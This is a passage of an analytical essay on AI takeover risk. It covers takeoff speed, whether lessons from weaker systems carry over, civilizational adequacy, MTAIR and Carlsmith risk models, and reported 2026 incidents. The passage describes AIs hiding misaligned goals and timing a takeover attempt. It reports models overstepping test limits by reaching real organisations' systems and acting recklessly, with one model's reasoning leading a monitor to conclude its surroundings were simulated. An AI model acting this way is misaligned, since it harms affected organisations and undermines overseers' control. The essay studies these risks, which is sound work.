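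Another commenter on Barak's review worked through how this might happen. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, the AI knows this, and it will try only once it thinks the chance has reached 23%. Its ability rises smoothly, but it behaves perfectly for 22 days and then tries to take over on day 23.

A cautious company might trick the AI into thinking its chances are five points better than they are. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and the company would probably survive and learn something. But if the AI waits until it thinks its chance is 99%, the same trick leads it to try when its real chance is 94%. The company is also unlikely to know what the AI is waiting for, or a takeover's real chance of success.

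Barak doesn't dispute that AI could eventually be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but he thinks it would probably give some sign of its intentions before then. Instead of one Bob, he imagines many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and become managers, then run a town, a province and perhaps a whole country. Each would have to hide its true intentions perfectly, despite not yet being perfect at anything else. He expects failures to grow for a long time before one could kill everyone, so people would fail only after missing many chances. He adds that because several companies would each run many copies of their systems, at least some of the AIs that tried to escape would probably give themselves away.

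The post *continuity assumptions* likewise lists systems that smooth progress should produce, including early ones that attempt deception but are bad at it, which researchers could catch and study. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some disasters might come first, but they say these would almost necessarily involve a much less intelligent AI. That limits what people could learn from a disaster, but the objection is strong only if the AI just below the threshold is also much less intelligent than the one that crosses it, which won't be the case if progress is gradual.

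A better objection is that the failures researchers could learn most from may be the hardest to detect. A commenter on Barak's review distinguished the ability to hide misaligned goals reliably from the ability to take over. If AIs gain the first ability long before the second, researchers can study only AIs that hide their goals badly, and the methods they develop must keep working on increasingly capable AIs until takeover becomes possible. AIs that deceive badly may also differ in important ways from those that deceive well. Gradual progress doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse by lengthening the period in which AIs can hide their goals but can't yet take over.

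Speed matters to the pessimist case even without a jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told Barak that he expects progress to be fairly continuous, but too fast for an AI to seize its company's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another AI succeeds. If he expected several such failures first, he would think that people had several chances to learn how to control AIs of that power. He worries that there will be too few failures, and a steady but very fast takeoff would cause that just as a jump would.

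Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first that could end the world. He suggests they may be assuming a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The threshold argument doesn't need such a leap, because the clean break can be in what the AI can get away with. But an AI just above the threshold may have much the same abilities and ways of thinking as one just below it, in which case most of what developers know about one should apply to the other. So the threshold argument explains why the last test is the dangerous one, but it doesn't show that developers should expect to fail it.

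### How the world will have changed

By the time an AI can take over, people may know much more about alignment than they do today. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this point in his review of the book, and Collier says it helped her put her objection into words. Shlegeris is sympathetic to a qualified version of the book's title, that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But before an AI can take over, powerful AI may have been in use for years, and researchers may have seen many AIs do unintended and noticeably harmful things.

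To justify their unqualified title, Yudkowsky and Soares must claim either that superintelligence will arrive while the world still looks much as it does now, or that any changes before then won't matter. The first claim requires a fast takeoff or a very early date. Shlegeris thinks they rely on the second and say almost nothing to defend it, whereas he sees many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence.

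His point shows where an argument can depend on a belief about takeoff without mentioning it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can go from "today's methods would fail" to "the methods we end up using will fail", because there will be little time to find better ones, but a person who expects a slow one needs another reason to draw that conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares do have such an argument, although it is more about AI's help with alignment research than about other possible changes. According to Kraus, they argue that any AI able to discover useful methods for aligning a superintelligence would be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They also say that people couldn't tell which of its proposals were right. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that whatever makes an AI seem friendly probably won't make it deeply friendly once it has invented new technology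 and given itself new options.

This argument works only if there is little or no useful middle ground between AI too weak to help and AI too dangerous to trust. Barak thinks such divisions are too sharp, because different skills will pass human level at different times. Collier expects a very wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't take over alone. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments, however intelligent the AI was.

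A wide middle range doesn't guarantee useful help with alignment, because AI could become good at mathematics and persuasion long before it became good at alignment research. But the wider the range and the longer AI takes to cross it, the harder it is to be confident that people and AIs won't learn enough about alignment along the way.

### How much slow progress helps

A made-up example shows how the risk depends on the number of steps and on how well lessons carry over. Suppose the first AI able to take over is ten capability steps beyond the systems developers can already align. Suppose also that each step has a 15% chance of introducing a new flaw, and that any flaw still present when AI becomes able to take over is fatal.

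If developers take all ten steps at once, they survive only if no step introduces a flaw. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the risk of catastrophe is about 80%.

Now suppose they take one step with each generation of models. Flaws from the first nine steps appear in systems that can't yet take over, which gives developers a chance to correct them. Let c be the chance that they find a given flaw, fix it, and have the fix still work in the tenth generation. They get no such chance with a flaw that first appears in the tenth. The risk is then

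1 − (1 − 0.15 × (1 − c))⁹ × 0.85

Developers could also cover the same distance in a hundred smaller steps. Each would need a 1.6% chance of a new flaw for the risk without any corrections to stay at 80%. The results are:

| Chance that a lesson carries over (c) | One large step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 58% | 56% |
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 16% |
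| 100% | 80% | 15% | 2% |

If no lessons carry over, taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the risk. If half of them do, ten steps are much safer than one, but a hundred are hardly safer than ten. Adding still more steps greatly reduces the risk only when nearly every lesson carries over. Two people who both expect ten steps could put the risk at 26% and 80% only because they disagree about c, the share of lessons that carry over.

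Hidden goals would lower c when it matters most. Suppose 90% of lessons carry over from the first five generations, but later models hide their flaws so well that developers learn nothing more. The risk with ten steps then rises from 26% to 59%.

A very fast takeoff could also lower c, even with the same number of steps, because developers would have less time to study each generation. Real flaws also wouldn't be independent, unlike those in the example. If they all came from one basic misunderstanding, nearly all of the risk might depend on whether developers corrected it.

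The table also covers only the first critical try. Carlsmith notes that people may succeed at it and then build something more powerful, which creates another critical try. If they took a hundred more of the small steps, each with a 1.6% chance of a fatal flaw, they would face a further 80% risk. Small steps make this later period safer only if people, or AIs they can already trust, can contain a new AI that goes wrong.

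### High risk and near-certainty

The claim that AI is very dangerous does not depend much on a fast takeoff. It requires that an AI, or a group of AIs, could eventually take over, and that methods tested on weaker systems have a substantial chance of failing on the systems that could do so. Both seem plausible without a sudden jump in capabilities. In the example, the risk stays above 50% even with a hundred steps, if only half the lessons carry over. Someone who rejects the claim because progress will be gradual must therefore also believe that most lessons will carry over.

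Near-certainty requires much stronger assumptions. With ten steps and half the lessons carrying over, the risk reaches 99% only if each generation has about a 65% chance of a new fatal flaw, instead of 15%. A pessimist could believe that, or could believe that almost nothing carries over. They could also doubt that companies and governments would act on what they learned, which is a separate reason to think that slow progress wouldn't help. But each of these strong claims needs its own defence, because none of them follows from the existence of a first critical try.

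Yudkowsky told Kosoy that he believes alignment is that hard, so learning that takeoff will be slow should change his estimate very little. It should matter far more to someone who expects catastrophe mainly because of a sharp gain. In the example, that person's estimate would fall from 80% to 26% if they thought nine in ten lessons carry over.

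## Whether society would respond well enough, at any speed

Lessons from weaker systems reduce the risk only if someone acts on them. A company can find a flaw, understand it and release the model anyway, and a government can read the company's report and do nothing. *Civilizational adequacy* is how well developers, governments and society would notice the danger and act on it. People who agree about takeoff speed can still disagree about this.

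### What an adequate response consists of

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* presents the book as a way to guess where society will fail to pursue a widely shared goal. Yudkowsky defines adequacy relative to a goal and a price. Part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious chance to do so, but it might still be hopeless at something harder.

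One of his examples shows how well-meaning people can fail as a group. Suppose medical researchers take on any project that earns enough citations, and funders pay for any project that brings enough prestige. Then nobody studies a cheap treatment that would bring neither. One altruistic researcher or funder can't fix this alone, because the study needs both.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups: people who make decisions without bearing the results, people who know things that others can't check, and, above all, bad equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. AI development has all three. Executives who train a risky model impose most of the danger on other people, outsiders can't easily check what a company says about its model, and a company that slows down alone may just give a rival the lead.

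How hard that last trap is to escape depends on what the companies want. If each would slow down once it was sure the others would too, they need only a way to check on each other. If each would prefer to race whatever the others did, somebody also has to penalise racing.

A good response to AI risk has at least four parts. Somebody has to notice the danger, the people in charge have to agree that it is real, they need the power to act, and they have to use that power competently. Each part can fail by itself. A company's safety team may notice a flaw but lack the authority to delay a release. A government may have authority over the company but employ nobody who can judge the quality of the company's safety tests.

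For companies, Yudkowsky set out a standard in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (written in 2017, published in 2022). According to a 2017 summary that his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger quotes in the comments, an adequate project has strong security, keeps its research secret, has trustworthy leaders, is committed to the common good, thinks about failure as security engineers do, has enough resources and heavily prioritizes alignment. It also needs a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. Most of them would be just as hard to meet in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, but the value of a few months' lead depends on how fast everyone is moving.

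### Why more time might not help

Someone can expect ten years of gradual progress and also expect institutions to waste them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares bases his pessimism about institutions on the COVID pandemic. He told colleagues in early 2021 that improving biosecurity was a practice run for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few people do this work, public money often pays for it, and no large industry depends on it. Even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, governments hadn't come close to a global ban. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument that it is dangerous is more abstract, so Soares expects governments to do worse.

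Several people replied that one failure is weak evidence. They suggested other cases, including the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the taboo against chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. This suggests that AI would be hard to ban, because it is extremely profitable. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, since many states had reason to want them. But the two superpowers also had strong reasons to stop other states from getting them, and enough influence to do it.

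A better reply is that a warning could help without government action. It could lead more researchers to work on alignment and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety methods. Another reader of Soares's post suggested that leading companies might agree to slow deployment without any change in policy, which could give safety researchers a couple more years.

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about companies too. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares them with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause and fix it, and six of the seven later attempted moon landings succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. The criticism is partly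 about companies' attitudes, but even a very conscientious company couldn't investigate an AI the way NASA investigated the spacecraft, because nobody understands how the AI works.

Gradual progress could also make people less likely to react. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which argues for halting frontier AI development, lists eight conditions for an event to prompt effective action. The event must be likely to happen, come early enough, make a strong impression, be sudden, surprise people, be traceable to AI, and turn people against further AI development. Somebody must also have a suitable policy ready. A slow takeoff makes it easier for a warning to come in time but harder for it to be sudden and surprising, because people get used to each small step. Even a shocking event may produce the wrong reaction, such as a demand for more AI to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

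### Why speed still matters

Takeoff speed determines how quickly institutions have to act. A law that takes three years to pass and enforce could be very useful in a ten-year takeoff but useless in a one-year takeoff.

A made-up model shows how this interacts with doubts about society. Suppose there is some chance that institutions never respond adequately. If they do respond, the wait follows an exponential distribution, with an average of four years. The chance that they respond before a takeoff of T years is over is then

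P(in time) = (1 − P(never)) × (1 − e^(−T/4))

| Chance they never respond adequately | In time for a one-year takeoff | In time for a ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 4% | 18% |

Takeoff speed should matter a great deal to someone who thinks institutions are merely slow. It should matter much less to someone who thinks they will probably never respond adequately, because on that view institutions have an 18% chance of doing so even with ten years.

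The chance that institutions never respond may depend on what happens before superintelligence arrives. Kraus complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sometimes assumes society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. In the book's takeover story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's attacks, and hundreds of companies adopt the AI without any real safety testing. He thinks job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions could alarm people enough to make governments act. If ten years of such harms lowered the chance that institutions never respond from the table's 80% to 50%, the chance of a response in time would rise from 18% to 46%. If people got used to the harms instead, it would stay at 18%.

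### How good the response has to be

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that in 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, and that COVID made him less confident. He expects strong social and political pressure to talk about AI's role in existing conflicts instead of the risk of losing control of AI. He also thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

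Christiano expects more from policy than Yudkowsky does. Restricting access to powerful computers, for instance, would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival is. So they disagree partly about what such a success would achieve.

Yudkowsky thinks society's response would achieve very little. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he attributed his gloom mainly to technical rather than social difficulties. He thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but that even a handful of cooperating companies couldn't align an AI powerful enough to stop the next group from building a misaligned one three months or two years later. He doubted that public fear would help. It might lead to a short delay that nobody knew how to use, or officials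 might use it to argue for building a powerful AI first.

The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since everyone would survive if humanity agreed not to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical at any level of coordination he found remotely plausible. They may not have disagreed about any facts. How much of Yudkowsky's pessimism is about society depends partly on whether one considers a worldwide halt a realistic option. By 2025 he was publicly calling for an international treaty to bring about a halt, though that doesn't mean he expected one.

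Bensinger (2023) defends a similar position in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, had suggested that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, and that it seemed overconfident because people don't think sociology is predictable. Bensinger answers that the argument needs only weak claims about society. One is that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AI, at least one would. This claim is weak because even if each company independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all fifty did would be only about 8%.

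He adds that whether a response is adequate depends on what the problem requires. He thinks alignment requires something far outside what society has ever done, so he doesn't need detailed views on politics to be confident that society won't do it. He would still very much expect a catastrophe if public panic delayed superintelligence by twenty years.

Stefan Schubert, another participant in that exchange, argued that nobody should be very sure of catastrophe, because whether AI causes one depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will respond. Bensinger accepted that there is a tension and called uncertainty about society one of his largest reasons for hope. The argument is strong against extreme estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 99.5% can give at most a 1% chance to any response that would cut the risk to 50%. Experience with COVID could justify a low probability for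 such a response, but 1% is very low for something that governments have barely tried.

People can also agree completely about society and still be far apart on the risk. In this made-up example, a moderate and a pessimist both give each kind of response the same probability:

| Society's response | Chance, according to both | Risk given this response (moderate) | Risk given this response (pessimist) |
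|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 50% | 40% | 99% |
| Modest, such as compulsory tests and short pauses | 40% | 10% | 97% |
| Strong, such as a worldwide halt lasting decades | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall risk | | 24.5% | 94.3% |

The moderate and the pessimist are about 70 points apart because they disagree about how hard alignment is, which determines how much a modest response would help. None of the gap comes from their forecasts of what society will do. If they learned that the response would be modest, the moderate's estimate would fall to 10% and the pessimist's would rise to 97%, because the pessimist would have lost the only response that offered much hope.

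*Success without dignity* describes why a moderate might think a modest response is enough. Aligning AI of roughly human ability could be easy, though it could also be very hard. If it is easy, even careless developers could do it, aligned systems would greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and society wouldn't have to be especially wise to get through the next stage.

### How the companies responded in 2026

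In 2026 several AI companies had to respond to their own failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing. OpenAI had an incident too, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

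A pessimist can point out how badly Anthropic did at noticing the incidents. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said that its first search of the records had missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly. One kind of monitor would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic took seven months to find one of the incidents even though the models never tried to hide what they had done, so it might never catch a model that did try.

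A moderate can reply that this is what learning from failure looks like. Anthropic published the incidents, widened its search to about 481 million records, corrected its own explanation within two months, gave METR broad access to investigate, and added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks. In a simulation of the worst case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the incidents. That is a clear improvement, though 30% is still high, the simulation may not predict how the models would behave in reality, and nothing shows that the improvement came from studying the incidents.

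Anthropic searched its training for the cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single one, though it suspects that updated training environments have made such reasoning rarer in its newer models. It would count against the pessimist if companies learned to trace such behaviour to its source and remove it, as NASA did with the fire, and against the moderate if more capable models kept doing the same things after each round of fixes and the companies released them anyway.

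OpenAI went further and stopped some of its work. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These are real sacrifices, which a company is unlikely to make just for appearances. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

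The next pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This happened about a month after OpenAI had described its new barriers between risky research and the internet. A pessimist can say that the company failed at what it had just tried to fix, while a moderate can say that it responded more strongly the second time. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert. The two figures cover different stages, but being able to shut down a job within seconds is clearly useful.

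At eleven days, the pause doesn't favour either view very much. Bensinger thinks even twenty years wouldn't be enough, and moderates never expected companies to stop for good. Pessimists would have more trouble explaining a pause that lasted until outside assessors were satisfied, even if OpenAI lost its lead by waiting. If OpenAI instead resumed work with the fault unfixed because a rival was catching up, that would be harder for moderates to explain.

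### How governments responded

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. California's law also protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as a first among the states.

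A moderate can take some encouragement from this. Lawmakers acted before any catastrophe, and companies have adjusted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that California's law and the EU's AI Act define as posing catastrophic or systemic risks, and in some cases it applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

A pessimist can answer that these laws mostly require companies to publish, report and submit to audits. A reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody at the company has noticed, as with Anthropic's fourth. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The audits Illinois requires could also start too late. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year of November 2026 if development doesn't slow down, and the audits would miss that, though they might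 be very valuable in a ten-year takeoff.

The pessimist would have underestimated these laws if an audit led a company to withhold a profitable model, while the moderate would have overestimated them if companies kept breaking the rules and treated the fines as a business expense.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. In August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported at the time. But some lawyers argue that an exemption for research means the law doesn't cover tests done before a model's release. If they are right, the Commission noticed the danger and took it seriously but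 lacks power over the testing that caused it.

The US Federal Trade Commission has a different weakness, which is that the consumer protection law it enforces wasn't designed to stop AI from taking over. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of that law. The agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, and it might force companies to be more honest about their safeguards, but a company could describe a dangerous model with complete honesty.

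A pessimist can see both inquiries as evidence that governments are using tools made for other problems. That view would look worse if the Commission kept a model off the market until the developer proved it could contain the model. A moderate can see the inquiries as evidence that officials don't ignore warnings, even when the harm was small, though this would be harder to maintain if the Commission dropped the matter over the research exemption and the American inquiry ended with a promise to change some marketing.

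So far, events fit Kraus's criticism better than the book's story, in which society sleepwalks and nobody suspects the AI. In 2026 the companies themselves announced what their models had done. But the pessimist's argument depends only on society doing much less than the problem requires. Pauses of a few weeks and some reporting rules could fit that description, since they would be enough only if alignment is fairly easy.

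A coordinated slowdown would be a more revealing test. According to Axios, all the frontier AI companies have signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated approach to pacing that outsiders can verify. Companies would say this if each were willing to slow down once it was sure the others would. Governments could test that willingness by offering to verify the slowdown. If the companies accepted and kept to a slower pace for years, pessimists would have to stop claiming that competition makes restraint impossible, though those who agree with Bensinger would still ask what anyone had learned about alignment in the meantime. If the companies refused or cheated, moderates would have to place much more of their hope in governments that can force companies to slow down.

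## Maps and premise-by-premise models of AI risk

A model can show how much each of a person's beliefs about takeoff, alignment and institutions contributes to their overall estimate of AI risk, which a list of disagreements doesn't show. Each claim in the model is a node, and an arrow connects one node to another wherever the first claim affects the probability of the second. Two people can enter their own probabilities, calculate the risk that each set implies, and then swap one number at a time to see which swaps bring their results closer together.

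Suppose Erin gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance and Frank gives it 20%. Both think alignment fails 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% of the time in a slow one, and that half of these failures end in catastrophe. Erin's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is then 32.5% and Frank's is 20%. If Frank adopted Erin's takeoff forecast, he would also reach 32.5%, so the whole gap comes from their takeoff forecasts. If Frank instead thought alignment failed 40% of the time at any speed, his estimate would still be 20%. But adopting Erin's forecast would not change it, because his model would have no arrow from takeoff speed to alignment.

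### From a diagram to a model

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents an early map of this kind, which doesn't assign probabilities. Its main boxes contain disputed questions, such as whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent with goals. Arrows lead from the possible answers to the scenarios and research approaches they support. The arrows represent evidence and loose connections, not logical implications, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly.

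Three of the boxes are about takeoff. One covers whether AI will jump in ability before it reaches human level, perhaps because of a new algorithm or a much larger system. Another covers whether it will jump from human level to something far beyond, most likely by improving itself. The third covers whether a single self-improving system is more likely than many systems that share the work of AI research. Cottier and Shah separate the two jumps for strategic reasons and because of how AI may develop around human level, and they note that published work hadn't made the distinction very clear. Either jump would leave less opportunity to correct mistakes, so someone who hopes to make AI safe through trial and error has to believe that neither will happen.

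The diagram also includes "creeping failure", a route to catastrophe that needs no jump, in which small problems accumulate as people come to rely on AI. But the diagram has little about how people would respond. A commenter pointed out that it omits non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be cautious by default. So it separates several beliefs about takeoff but can't be used to compare them with beliefs about civilizational adequacy.

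The report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map that builds on Cottier and Shah's. Its early modules cover analogies with evolution and past technologies, and the ways developers might reach human-level AI. Later modules cover how AI might advance from there, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how a catastrophe might happen. Some arrows run from evidence to conclusion rather than from cause to effect. For example, human-level AI arriving soon would be evidence that few breakthroughs remain, so the map has an arrow from the arrival date to the number of breakthroughs.

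### How MTAIR represents takeoff

The project's post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* splits takeoff into four outputs: whether there is a discontinuity, whether there is an intelligence explosion, how fast the economy grows afterwards, and whether AI capabilities are spread across many systems or concentrated in a few.

A *discontinuity* here is a very large and sudden jump in ability around human level that doesn't come from AI improving itself. The inputs to this node depend on whether developers are waiting for hardware or for ideas. If they are waiting for hardware, the input is whether a system with slightly too little computing power is almost as capable as one with enough. If they are waiting for ideas, a jump could happen because only a few breakthroughs remain, so each is a large part of the problem, or because the last idea makes everything else work, as the last gear does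 in a machine. The team's draft definition of "few" is at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. A jump could also come just after human level, if developers have enough spare computing power to run the first such system very fast or in huge numbers.

Two routes lead to the node for an intelligence explosion. The software route, in which AI improves AI, requires that improvements don't become harder too quickly, that there is no ceiling just above human level, and that progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on something like slow physical experiments. On the hardware route, AI designs better and cheaper chips, which allow more AIs to do research and design even better chips. Total capability could then explode even if no individual system became more intelligent.

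In the model, an intelligence explosion leads to ever-faster economic growth. Without one, the model estimates growth from earlier transitions, such as the Industrial Revolution, and adjusts for how hard further improvements are. A discontinuity makes it likely that one project will at first have no comparable rivals, but an intelligence explosion doesn't directly have this effect, since progress could speed up equally for everyone.

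The team used these four outputs to summarise well-known positions:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after human-level AI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Output takes years or longer to double |
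| Capabilities spread across many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the summary is right, Yudkowsky and Christiano both believe that AI will eventually cause an intelligence explosion, so that belief can't explain their disagreement. The discontinuity is a better explanation. This fits the 2022 lists, where far more of Christiano's objections depend on sharp gains than on an explosion. However, MTAIR's discontinuity isn't quite the same as sharp capability generalisation, because it covers only the jump in ability. Other modules cover whether alignment keeps up.

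### Two routes to catastrophe

*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a later post in the series, connects these nodes to the outcomes. In the model, AI ends up misaligned if developers neither align it beforehand nor correct it as they go. It counts as a catastrophe if a misaligned project gains and uses a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is the ability to neutralise any opposition.

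One route to catastrophe starts with a discontinuity, for example if a single missing idea takes AI from well below human level to well above it. Developers would have little time to notice and fix misbehaviour, so the system would be more likely to stay misaligned. It would also have no comparable rivals, so it would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage unless governments or other institutions prevented this. Someone who comes to expect a discontinuity should raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe for both reasons.

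Another route, which the post calls Extreme Moloch, doesn't require a discontinuity, an explosion or even misalignment. AI does exactly what its owners want, but they compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value. Someone could enter the lowest possible probabilities in the nodes for a discontinuity and an explosion and still get a high risk from this route. Those nodes affect it only indirectly. A slow takeoff makes Extreme Moloch slightly more likely because it makes a decisive advantage less likely, and competition continues only if no project gains one.

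Other routes to catastrophe depend partly on takeoff speed. In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly wrong. This can happen gradually, although in the model, faster economic growth makes society more likely to depend on AI. Some safety research aims to align AI on the first try. If it works, how fast AI advances afterwards matters much less.

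The team admits that this part of the model is too black-and-white. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where some powerful AI systems are aligned and others aren't. Christiano's hopes rest largely on aligned AI helping people deal with unaligned systems, so entering his probabilities in the model would leave out a large part of his reasons for optimism.

### The missing probabilities

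MTAIR could locate a disagreement only after people had entered numbers, and it seems that the project never published any from experts. In 2021 the team described collecting them as a second stage that was still largely in planning. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, a post near the end of the series, asks readers what would be useful and how to proceed. The 2022 report says only that the software *can* incorporate probabilities. The project did treat readers' comments as a form of expert input, but comments on a map's structure don't show how likely anyone thinks each node is.

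The size of the map may be part of the reason. If a node depends on five yes-or-no questions, an expert has to estimate as many as 32 conditional probabilities for it, one for each combination of answers. Experts who think in terms of different nodes would also struggle to answer the same questionnaire. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a system meant to automate some of this work. A language model reads an argument about AI risk and lists the argument's claims and how they depend on each other. It then adds probabilities, which turns the outline into a *Bayesian network*, a map from which software can calculate the probability of any node.

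Meyer tried AMTAIR on several arguments, including Joseph Carlsmith's about power-seeking AI, and reports that it did in minutes what had taken people weeks. He adds that the extraction is still imperfect and the validation preliminary. Carlsmith's report is a favourable test because its premises and their probabilities are explicit. Most writing about AI risk contains few numbers, so a language model would have to supply many of them, and the network might then reflect the model's beliefs more than the writer's. For that reason AMTAIR can't replace asking people what they think, although it makes maps quicker to draw.

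### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is far smaller than MTAIR's, and people have actually put numbers on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and understands what it could do with more power. His argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with many different goals have reason to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He asks whether AI of this kind will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones above it are true:

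| Premise | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Developers can build this kind of AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
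| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He treats the figure as rough. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

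In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. Shorter timelines alone could hardly explain the increase, because even giving the timelines premise a probability of 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, had asked other people to review the report and estimate the same premises. Twelve of the reviews are public, ten of them under the reviewers' names:

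| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
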